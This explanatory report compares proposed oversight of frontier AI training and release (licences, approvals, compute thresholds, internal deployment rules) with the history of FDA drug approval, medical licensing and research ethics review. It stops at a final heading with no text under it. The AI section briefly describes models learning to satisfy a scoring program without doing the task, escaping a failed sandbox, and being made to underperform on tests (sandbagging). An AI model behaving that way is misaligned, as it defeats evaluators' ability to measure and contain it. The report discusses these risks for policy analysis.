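# Oversight of frontier AI training and release: licences, mandatory review and accountability, compared with medicine and research

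## What is overseen, and what an overseer can do

Oversight of frontier AI consists of the laws, official powers and private arrangements that let people outside an AI company inspect, delay, stop or punish the training and release of its most capable models. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. They can write, program and reason across many subjects, and they increasingly operate other software with little human help. A few well-funded companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

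Governments have been writing rules for frontier AI models since 2023, using vocabulary mostly from older fields. Drug regulators approve products, medical boards license doctors, and ethics committees review research on people before it begins. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a medicine is a fixed substance, while a developer keeps changing a model for as long as people use it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore treat everything from the start of the main training run onwards as the life of a single model, including changes after release, provided the same company makes them.

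### One model from plan to update

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, which training sets) on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, sets out what such a developer knows and when. Three to twelve months before training, it knows roughly how many chips it will have and how large the model might be. One to three months before, it has an architecture and an amount of data. Trial runs two to six weeks before make the estimates more precise, and in the final fortnight the developer commits the machines. The model cannot hurt anyone before it is trained, but if the developer wrongly expects it to be harmless, it will plan weak security and few tests. Outsiders can learn a good deal about data centres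 from company announcements, satellite images and power use, but not what their owners will train there.

Pre-training comes next and typically lasts two to six months. The model learns to predict the next token across the data and gains general abilities as a by-product. A developer can forecast the model's average score over many tests from the size of the run but, according to Erben and colleagues, cannot reliably forecast its performance on any single task. This is a problem because the abilities people fear, such as helping someone with a pathogen or a break-in to a computer network, are fairly specific. Thieves may also target the half-finished model. The cloud company that rents out the machines is the outsider best placed to observe this stage. It can use billing records and network traffic to tell a large training run from ordinary work and put an upper bound on its size. But a developer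 that owns its data centre has no cloud company to observe its training runs, and one that wants to hide a run can spread the work over several cloud companies.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on a family of freely downloadable models, describes one version. The company trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, first on chosen examples and then with rewards. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. A model at this stage can learn to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. If it practises with tools and a network connection, it can also reach real systems if its sandbox fails to contain it. From outside, this stage looks much like pre-training, with the same chips running in the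 same building. Erben and colleagues note that even measurements on each chip cannot separate processes that run in parallel.

The developer then tests the model or lets outside evaluators do so, and it decides what those evaluators can see. A model's failure on a dangerous task is weak evidence that it can't do the task, since the testers may have prompted it poorly. A developer can also train or prompt a model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and the version tested may differ from the one customers get.

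A company's own staff often use a model before anyone else does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this internal deployment and found its governance apparently absent. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use their strongest models this way to automate AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that these models run in different configurations from the public ones, with privileged access and for high-stakes work, so an error could spread into the company's code or the next model. Outsiders have the least visibility at this stage because internal use doesn't prompt the complaints, press reports and independent tests that follow a public release. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what the models can do, how staff use them,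 which safeguards apply and who is in charge, though they acknowledge that disclosure also has risks. The EU AI Act may already cover models that a company never releases, Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the National Law Review.

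Developers release a model either as an online service they control or as a download of its parameters, known as open weights. Outsiders can then examine the model without asking permission for the first time, and some try to misuse it and break its safeguards on a scale that no test team can match. The developer later updates the model by retraining it, connecting it to new tools or letting it compute for longer on each answer, and the test results from release day may no longer describe the product. Users notice changed behaviour and perhaps a new version number, but cannot tell what caused the change.

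### The tools and their timing

Eight tools recur across medicine, research and AI.

| Tool | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permits a person, firm or facility to do a kind of work; the authority can withdraw it | Before the work |
| Approval | Lets one particular product out, on the basis of required tests | Before release |
| Filing | Registers with or informs an authority, which may or may not have power to refuse | Usually before |
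| Audit | Has an outsider check records, systems or claims | Before or after |
| Incident report | Tells an authority about a harm or a near miss, by a deadline | After the event |
| Stop order | Forbids an activity to start or to continue | Before or during |
| Recall | Takes a product out of use | After release |
| Liability | Makes someone pay for harm or for a breach of duty | After the event |

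A licence covers a developer and an approval covers a model, so a licensed developer can still release a bad model unless somebody also has to approve it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a licence under which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. A filing may look similar but restrict developers far less. For example, a developer that tells the European Commission about a large training run can start it without waiting for an answer.

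Audits range from informal visits to legally binding demands. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information to model developers on 29 August 2026, including questions about security and outside evaluation. Stop orders are the strongest of these tools. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration can impose a clinical hold, which halts a drug trial or prevents it from starting. In AI, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market since 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

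Some of these tools, such as recall, carry over poorly to open-weight models. A developer can switch off an online service within minutes, but nobody can call back a file that thousands of people have already downloaded, such as DeepSeek-V4. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mostly Chinese group of experts and companies, recommends that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keep the ability to roll back or shut down the model. Rollback and shutdown are close to impossible with open weights, so protection has to come from the testing before deployment.

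Liability affects companies' behaviour before any harm occurs, because the prospect of paying damages makes them careful. But the deterrent weakens when the possible harm is larger than everything the company owns, and payment can't undo irreversible harm. These limits are the standard argument for acting earlier, and the argument against is that less is known at that stage. Erben and colleagues compared the moments at which a developer could notify an authority. They found that a notice at the planning stage gives the most time to prepare but is very uncertain, while a notice at the end of training is perfectly accurate but too late for prevention. They chose the last days before pre-training, when the developer has committed its machines but has not yet done most of the computation.

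Tools with the same name differ so much in force that it is more informative to ask who decides, at what stage, on what evidence, and with what power to stop the developer. With New York's summaries of internal use, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, based on its own assessment, while the model is already in use. Under current guidance the summary is due 30 days after the end of each quarter, so the state may not learn about a January experiment until the end of April. The only sanctions that the National Law Review lists are fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The companies covered have annual revenues above $500 million, so a first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

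### The compute threshold

The question about evidence is hardest to answer before training, when there is no model to examine. At that stage, an authority can examine the computation budget. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value for some quantity gets more scrutiny. For frontier models the quantity is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

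The Commission's guidelines offer a rough formula for standard language models in which every parameter works on every token (engineers call them dense):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more, which brings the total to six.

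| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The EU AI Act uses the lower threshold, and New York's RAISE Act uses the higher one. The developer of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model would therefore have extra duties in Europe but none under the RAISE Act.

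The answers are less certain than they look in the table. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, and 9 × 10^24 plus 30 per cent is 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the European line. Both laws also count later training. According to a figure cited by Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek spent about a fifth of the compute for its earlier model R1 on post-training. If the same share applied to the smallest model in the table, its total would be 1.1 × 10^25, also over the line. An outsider's check would be no more precise. The usual cross-check multiplies the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of capacity in use, and the result can differ by a factor of two from the estimate being checked.

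The formula is even harder to apply to newer designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens and has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it uses only 49 billion of them on any one token. Counting all the parameters gives 3.2 × 10^26 operations. Counting only the active ones, which is the sensible reading for a model that is not dense, gives 9.7 × 10^24. Post-training probably added the roughly 3 per cent needed to take that total past 10^25. The model would almost certainly fall below a 10^26 threshold, although DeepSeek itself places the model's reasoning only three to six months behind the frontier.

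*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the best-known defence of using compute. It argues that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it, a combination no rival measure offers. It recommends compute as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, but advises against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not settle whether a risky activity may go ahead, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

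Training compute is also an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation every year. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can change what a model does and typically uses less than 1 per cent of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A small model can learn from the answers of a large one, and the Commission's guidelines leave the training of the large one out of the small one's total. The biggest gap is probably inference, the computation a model uses to answer after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length, and finds that every existing threshold ignores this extra computation. Reinforcement learning does count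 towards the training total, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that both it and inference have become more important relative to pre-training.

The researcher Sara Hooker criticises compute thresholds because she thinks the link between compute and risk is too uncertain to write into law. Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold should identify the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day, and that the Commission can designate a dangerous smaller model by a separate decision. That answer is reasonable if the regulator is watching closely, but it does little when nobody outside the company knows that the smaller model is dangerous.

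The reply also leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. It has to fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to catch a fixed level of ability, but rise if the aim is to catch only the current leaders. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 for Europe because 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which makes it difficult to plan an inspectorate around that threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon cross the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

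The alternatives also have problems. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold, but chips get cheaper and accountants disagree about whether salaries and failed experiments count. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they are available only once the model exists, and a developer can deliberately lower them. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed number. That avoids an outdated threshold, but a developer planning a training run cannot know in advance whether the definition will cover the resulting model.

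## How medicines and doctors came to be licensed, 1906 to today

Under American drug law, almost anyone who wants to try an unapproved drug on people must first send a plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), regardless of the company's size. Congress took 56 years to establish this requirement, in three main steps, and two of the steps followed disasters.

### Three laws

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 followed years of press exposés of adulterated food and quack medicines. It banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded drugs and required labels to name certain ingredients, such as alcohol and opiates. But nobody had to test a medicine before selling it. Officials had to find a bad product on the market and then prove in court that it broke the law. The Supreme Court weakened the act in 1911 by ruling that it did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress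 outlawed such claims the following year, but only where the government could prove that the seller meant to defraud.

The FDA asked for a completely new law in 1933, which began a five-year fight in Congress, according to the FDA's list of milestones. The bill was still before Congress in 1937 when S. E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, dissolved the new antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid that would appeal to children. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) puts the deaths at 105, and the FDA's list puts them at 107. Many of the dead were children. The company had not tested the product for toxicity, and the law did not require it to. The FDA sent most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to investigate. According to The Scientist's *The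 Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company's only offence was using the word "elixir", which the law reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Most of the arguments over the bill had already been settled by 1937, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), and the deaths revived the stalled bill. From then on, a manufacturer had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. It didn't need explicit approval, because its application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

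The next disaster, mostly abroad, was caused by thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe malformations in perhaps 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. The drug never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept finding the safety evidence inadequate, and each request for more data restarted the 60-day review period. But the company seeking to sell it there had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug. The company did not need FDA approval to do this, and the doctors did not have to tell their patients that the drug was experimental.

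Congress closed that gap with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962. Companies now had to submit their plans before testing a drug on people, investigators generally had to obtain the participants' consent, and the FDA had to approve a drug explicitly before anyone could sell it. The amendments also required proof that a drug worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted this requirement for years, as part of a campaign about drug prices and marketing. It had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but he got the votes to pass it because of the disaster.

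Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes the resulting system as compulsory experiments combined with a veto based on their results. He argues that most of the cost to companies comes from the experiments and comparatively little from the decision itself. The veto also affects how companies behave after they win approval, because new drugs earn more than old ones and even a profitable company will soon need the same regulator to approve its next product.

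### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a molecule that might lower blood pressure first tests it in cells and animals. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, then requires the company to give the FDA the pharmacology and toxicology results that led it to think a human trial would be reasonably safe. Depending on the drug, these include the effects of single and repeated doses and any harm to fertility or a developing fetus. The company must also identify the people who reached that conclusion, give their qualifications, and supply full data tables from each toxicology study it mainly relies on, so that the FDA's reviewers can check the analysis themselves.

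These results go into an investigational new drug application, together with the drug's composition, the trial plan and the investigators' qualifications. The company also promises that an institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on people, will review every study. The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects or lets the trial start sooner. The company can therefore start a trial without the FDA's explicit approval, much as it could start selling a drug under the 1938 act.

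Human trials usually run in three phases, which can overlap. The participant numbers in the table come from the regulations. The shares come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 study that followed 9,704 drug programmes. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, produced it with two data companies.

| Stage | Typical number of people | Main purpose | Share that move on |
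|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | Find side effects and learn how the body handles rising doses | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Look for a benefit in patients and for common short-term risks | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Measure benefits and risks well enough to write the label | 58% |
| Marketing application | None | FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug | 91% |

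During the trials the company may not sell or test-market the drug. It can charge participants only with the FDA's written permission, and normally only for the direct cost of supplying the drug. Before raising the dose beyond the plan or enrolling many more people, it must submit the change to the FDA and get the review board's approval. If a change is needed to remove an immediate hazard, the company can make it first and report it afterwards.

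The company must report a suspected side effect to the FDA and to all its investigators if the reaction is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug. One case of liver injury can be enough, because drugs are a well-known cause of it. An event that is common among the patients anyway counts only if it is more frequent in the group taking the drug. The company must also report worrying results from animal tests or other people's studies. It has 15 calendar days from when it decides that the information qualifies. For an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, it has seven days from first receiving the information, so it has less room to delay that decision.

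The FDA's strongest power during this period is the clinical hold, which lets it stop a trial at any phase, by telephone if necessary, when participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, when the investigators are unqualified, or when the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risks. In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also stop a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its objectives. Officials first try to resolve the problem by discussion, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. Under a hold, no new participants may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

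The agency must explain a hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company sends a complete response, the FDA has another 30 days to answer. Silence no longer counts as permission, so the trial stays stopped until the FDA says otherwise, even if the agency misses its deadline. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* acknowledges that a number of commenters objected to both the grounds and the process for holds when the agency wrote these procedures into its regulations in 1987. The agency can also terminate the whole application. The company normally gets 30 days to respond and can ask for a hearing, but the FDA must terminate at once if it finds an immediate and substantial danger to health.

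The rules also bind the regulator to some extent. After phase 2, the company can meet FDA officials and agree on the design of the final trials. The FDA records the agreement in minutes and must then presume that trials following it are adequately designed, unless there is a significant scientific development.

Finally, the company applies to sell the drug. It must provide what the law calls substantial evidence of effectiveness, which means well-controlled studies that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that the benefits must also outweigh the risks. A drug too toxic to be approved for headaches can still be approved if it treats a deadly cancer.

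For decades the FDA took the law to require two successful trials. The statistical reason is that, at the usual standard of significance, a useless drug will look beneficial in about one trial in 40, but in both of two independent trials only about one time in 1,600. In 1997 Congress explicitly let the FDA accept one trial plus other confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 two of the agency's leaders, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one trial would become the default. They estimated that a single pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, and argued that two badly designed trials are no better than one. Deva Puranam, an industry adviser, objected in the same article that chance results could be mistaken for breakthroughs.

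Both men have since left the FDA. The agency's draft guidance of June 2026 treats a single trial with confirmatory evidence as a routine path to approval, but not the default, as Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) explains. If a company relies mainly on one trial and has only early-phase results to support it, that trial must be especially convincing, for example by showing a clear effect on survival with very little missing data.

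### What happens after approval

Even a large trial misses rare side effects. FDA's *Step 3* gives 300 to 3,000 participants as the usual size of phase 3, and notes that this phase supplies most of the safety data. Suppose all 3,000 take the drug and it causes liver failure in one person in 10,000. The chance that the trial contains no case at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

So three times out of four, the company and the FDA would see no cases of liver failure. If a million people then took the drug, about 100 would develop it.

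Oversight therefore continues after approval. Companies run further studies, often with several thousand patients, and since 2007 the FDA has been able to order them when a safety problem emerges. Companies have 15 days to report serious side effects that aren't on the label, and must send regular summaries of the rest. Doctors and patients can also report side effects but generally don't have to, so the FDA never hears about many of them. It also can't easily tell from reports alone how often a side effect occurs, because it doesn't know how many people took the drug without trouble.

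If a drug turns out to be unsafe or ineffective, the FDA can withdraw its approval after offering the company a hearing, but this can take years. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on preliminary evidence. A large follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't propose withdrawing the approval until 2020 and didn't withdraw it until April 2023. Most drugs that are taken off the market leave sooner because the manufacturer withdraws them voluntarily.

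Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known failure of the modern system. The FDA approved it in 1999 as a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older ones. The following year, Bombardier and colleagues published *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, a trial in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. It confirmed the benefit to the stomach, but 0.4 per cent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody could be certain whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, and the label did not include the finding until April 2002.

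A placebo-controlled trial eventually confirmed that rofecoxib raised cardiovascular risk. Merck was testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. Among 2,586 participants, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo (Bresalier and colleagues, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, 2005). Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004. Graham and colleagues, in a 2005 study in *The Lancet*, estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from relative risks to national prescriptions, but the harm would be serious even if the true number were a tenth as large.

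Side-effect reports were poorly suited to catching this problem. Heart attacks are common among older people with painful joints, so each patient's doctor saw little reason to suspect the drug. Showing the excess heart attacks took a randomised comparison, and the FDA could not at that time order a company to run one after an ordinary approval. Congress gave it that power in 2007, largely because of Vioxx. Merck agreed the same year to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits.

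### What the rules cost and what they prevent

The classic case against the 1962 amendments is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies had introduced about 40 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) a year before the amendments, and about 16 afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict that the old rate would have continued without the law, so he blamed the law for essentially the whole drop. He also looked for a compensating improvement in quality and found little. Overall, he judged that the amendments had cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

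Critics disputed both halves of Peltzman's calculation. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins replied in 1975 that he had inferred the value of drugs from what doctors prescribed, which is a poor guide if advertising has misled the doctors. Other economists doubted that the law explained the whole decline, since innovation was slowing in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which suggests that the American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug and that something else caused the rest of the decline. Britain is an imperfect control because it introduced its own safety reviews in the same decade, but the comparison is better than a forecast from one country's past.

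The 1962 law also applied the new effectiveness standard to drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone since 1938, and the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products, or about 31 per cent, ineffective for their claimed uses. Some of these may have sold poorly, which would help Peltzman's case, but the number is hard to reconcile with his view that the market was already removing bad drugs. The amendments probably did slow innovation, though by considerably less than he claimed, and removed many ineffective drugs.

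Multiplying the four recent success rates in the table gives 7.9 per cent, so about one drug in 13 that enters phase 1 reaches the market. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019), Wong, Siah and Lo traced individual drugs through their trials and got 13.8 per cent. The estimates depend on how drugs are counted, and FDA's share for phase 3 is only 25 to 30 per cent, about half the industry figure. On any of these counts, most drugs that look promising in animals prove ineffective, unsafe or not worth pursuing in people.

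Companies abandon most of these drugs themselves, so the FDA doesn't deserve credit for stopping all of them. But a company that could sell a drug after a good phase 2 trial would have much less reason to pay for phase 3. In 2017 the FDA published 22 examples of drugs, vaccines and devices with promising phase 2 results that phase 3 did not confirm. Fourteen failed on effectiveness, one on safety and seven on both. The agency picked the examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but they do show that patients would have been buying some ineffective or unsafe products if companies could sell them after phase 2.

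The current US government is more worried about delay. Under a pilot scheme that the FDA (2026) opened on 15 September, officials will review parts of an application as they arrive, before the 30-day period begins. They hope to fix problems early and impose fewer holds. The scheme will start with only eight to ten pairs of companies and research institutions, which the agency expects to choose by 18 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026). The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) also estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data that a first trial requires.

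The FDA may not be able to remove much of the delay. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, told BioSpace that most delays in early trials arise at the hospitals and clinics that run them (*Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out*). The FDA says that a first trial in people can take up to two years in the United States. The 30-day wait for the agency's answer is about 4 per cent of that, and preparing the application takes far longer.

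### Doctors

The FDA decides which drugs companies may sell and what they may claim about them, but it does not supervise the doctors who prescribe them. The FDA's rules on experimental drugs (eCFR) exempt doctors who prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use in ordinary practice. Such prescribing is common. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006) that 21 per cent of prescriptions for a sample of common drugs were for unapproved uses, and that about three-quarters of these had little or no scientific support.

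The states regulate doctors. The Supreme Court upheld their power to license doctors in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), and each state now has at least one medical board, usually with a majority of doctors and some lay members. Applicants must earn a medical degree, pass a series of national examinations and complete at least a year of supervised hospital training, though many states require considerably more training. Practising without a licence is a crime. Doctors must renew their licences every few years, generally after some continuing education, but most boards don't re-examine them.

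Boards mostly learn about bad doctors from complaints, courts and hospitals. After investigating and giving the doctor a chance to respond, a board can reprimand or fine the doctor, or restrict, suspend or revoke their licence. In an emergency it can suspend the licence before holding a hearing. A hospital can stop a doctor from working there whatever the board decides. Since 1990 hospitals have had to check a national data bank of disciplinary actions and malpractice payments before they let a doctor practise, which makes it harder to escape a bad record by moving to another state.

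A patient can also sue, but must show that the doctor's care fell below the standard expected of a competent colleague and that this caused the injury. A bad outcome alone does not prove negligence, and a doctor with a clean licence can still be liable. Yet *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991), which compared hospital records with legal claims in New York, found that fewer than 2 per cent of negligent injuries led to a claim.

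Drug-style approval would not work for doctors. A drug company can test one fixed product on thousands of people and report the average result, but a doctor makes thousands of different decisions that no board could review in advance. The state therefore checks doctors' training at the start and relies on discipline and lawsuits after that. This is tolerable partly because a careless doctor harms patients one at a time, whereas Vioxx reached millions of people before Merck withdrew it.

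The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing mainly lets doctors limit their own numbers and raise their fees. It is hard to test whether patients get better care in return, because every American state now licenses doctors. There is more useful evidence on discipline. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016), Studdert and colleagues examined 66,426 malpractice payments over ten years and found that about 1 per cent of all doctors accounted for 32 per cent of them. The payments were already in the national data bank, so licensing boards could have identified many of these doctors without waiting for another complaint.

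## How research on people and pathogens came to be reviewed, 1947 to today

American drug law first required trial participants' consent in 1962, but only for experimental drugs, and no independent committee had to read the plan. Most other research on people had even fewer rules. Today's review system took shape in the 1970s and, like drug law, followed a scandal.

In August 1947 an American military court at Nuremberg concluded the trial of 23 people, most of them doctors, over experiments that had maimed and killed concentration-camp prisoners, and convicted 16. Its judgment also set out ten rules for experiments on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The code makes voluntary consent essential and lets participants leave. It also requires the scientist in charge to stop if continuing is likely to injure or kill someone, but that scientist may be the person who most wants to continue.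 No American statute adopted the code, and many American researchers thought it was meant only for Nazis.

In *Ethics and Clinical Research* (1966), the Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 ethically dubious studies, many from leading institutions. The same year, the US Public Health Service began to require committee review at institutions that took its research grants. But the service was running its own study around Tuskegee, Alabama. Since 1932 it had followed about 600 Black men, some 400 of them with syphilis, and told them they were being treated for "bad blood". The researchers withheld penicillin from the men even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s.

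Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, complained about the study in 1966 and again in 1968. In 1969 the service convened a panel, made up almost entirely of doctors, which advised continuing the study. It ended in 1972, after Buxtun took the story to the press and the Associated Press published it. By then syphilis had killed at least 28 of the men and possibly more than 100.

Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required review boards at institutions seeking Public Health Service money for research on people. It also created a commission to work out the underlying principles, and the commission's Belmont Report (1979) named three. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part and protecting those who can't decide for themselves. Beneficence means weighing possible harm against possible benefit, and justice means sharing the burdens and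 benefits of research fairly. In June 1991 more than a dozen federal departments and agencies adopted the same regulations, the Common Rule. The notice in the Federal Register (1991) required institutions without an existing agreement to negotiate an assurance of compliance before starting the research.

### The review board

The Common Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), requires an institutional review board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study can answer questions about it but cannot vote. A panel like the one that let the Tuskegee study continue would probably not meet these requirements.

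To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. The researchers must select participants fairly, then obtain and document their informed consent unless the rules allow an exception. Where appropriate, the plan must provide for monitoring the data and protecting privacy.

The board can approve the plan, demand changes or refuse. A single experienced member can approve some low-risk studies, but only the full board can refuse one. Under the rules reproduced in Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research*, the institution's leaders may block a study the board has approved but cannot approve one it has rejected. The board can also suspend or end a study if researchers ignore its requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

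Under the rules, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board can therefore reject a trial because it endangers volunteers, but has no mandate to reject one because its results might help someone make a weapon.

The federal Office for Human Research Protections enforces the Common Rule mainly through funding. After a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, the office suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people for several days. Relias Media's *Spotlight on Compliance* lists more ordinary failings the office has found, including boards that lost their quorum during a meeting, met without a nonscientist or did not properly review changes to a study.

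### How consistent and costly review is

Review boards often disagree about the same study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), by Green, Lowery and colleagues, reports how 43 Department of Veterans Affairs sites handled one low-risk observational study. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to the full board and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process, or nearly 110 hours per site.

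Some boards are also too lenient. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, invented a company and a surgical gel, then submitted a fake trial plan to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, but the third approved it. Companies choose and pay these boards, so a lenient one may attract more customers. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required most federally funded American studies with several sites to use a single board. This prevents boards from reaching contradictory verdicts on the same study, but it also means that no second board can notice what the first one missed.

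Sugarman and colleagues estimated in *The Cost of Institutional Review Boards in Academic Medical Centers* (2005) that American academic medical centres spent a median of about $742,000 a year on running a review board. Delays caused by review can do more harm than the expense. Michigan hospitals had used a simple checklist to sharply reduce bloodstream infections in intensive care, but in 2007 the federal office decided that the project had needed full ethical review. The organisers stopped collecting data until the office reversed its position early the next year.

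The benefits are harder to measure, because an injury that a board prevents leaves no record. Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011) and found plenty of evidence of inconsistency, but no study that tested whether boards protect participants. The case for boards therefore rests mostly on history. Tuskegee is fairly convincing evidence that somebody outside the research team should be able to refuse permission for a study, but it doesn't show how much paperwork that requires.

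### Stopping a trial on early results

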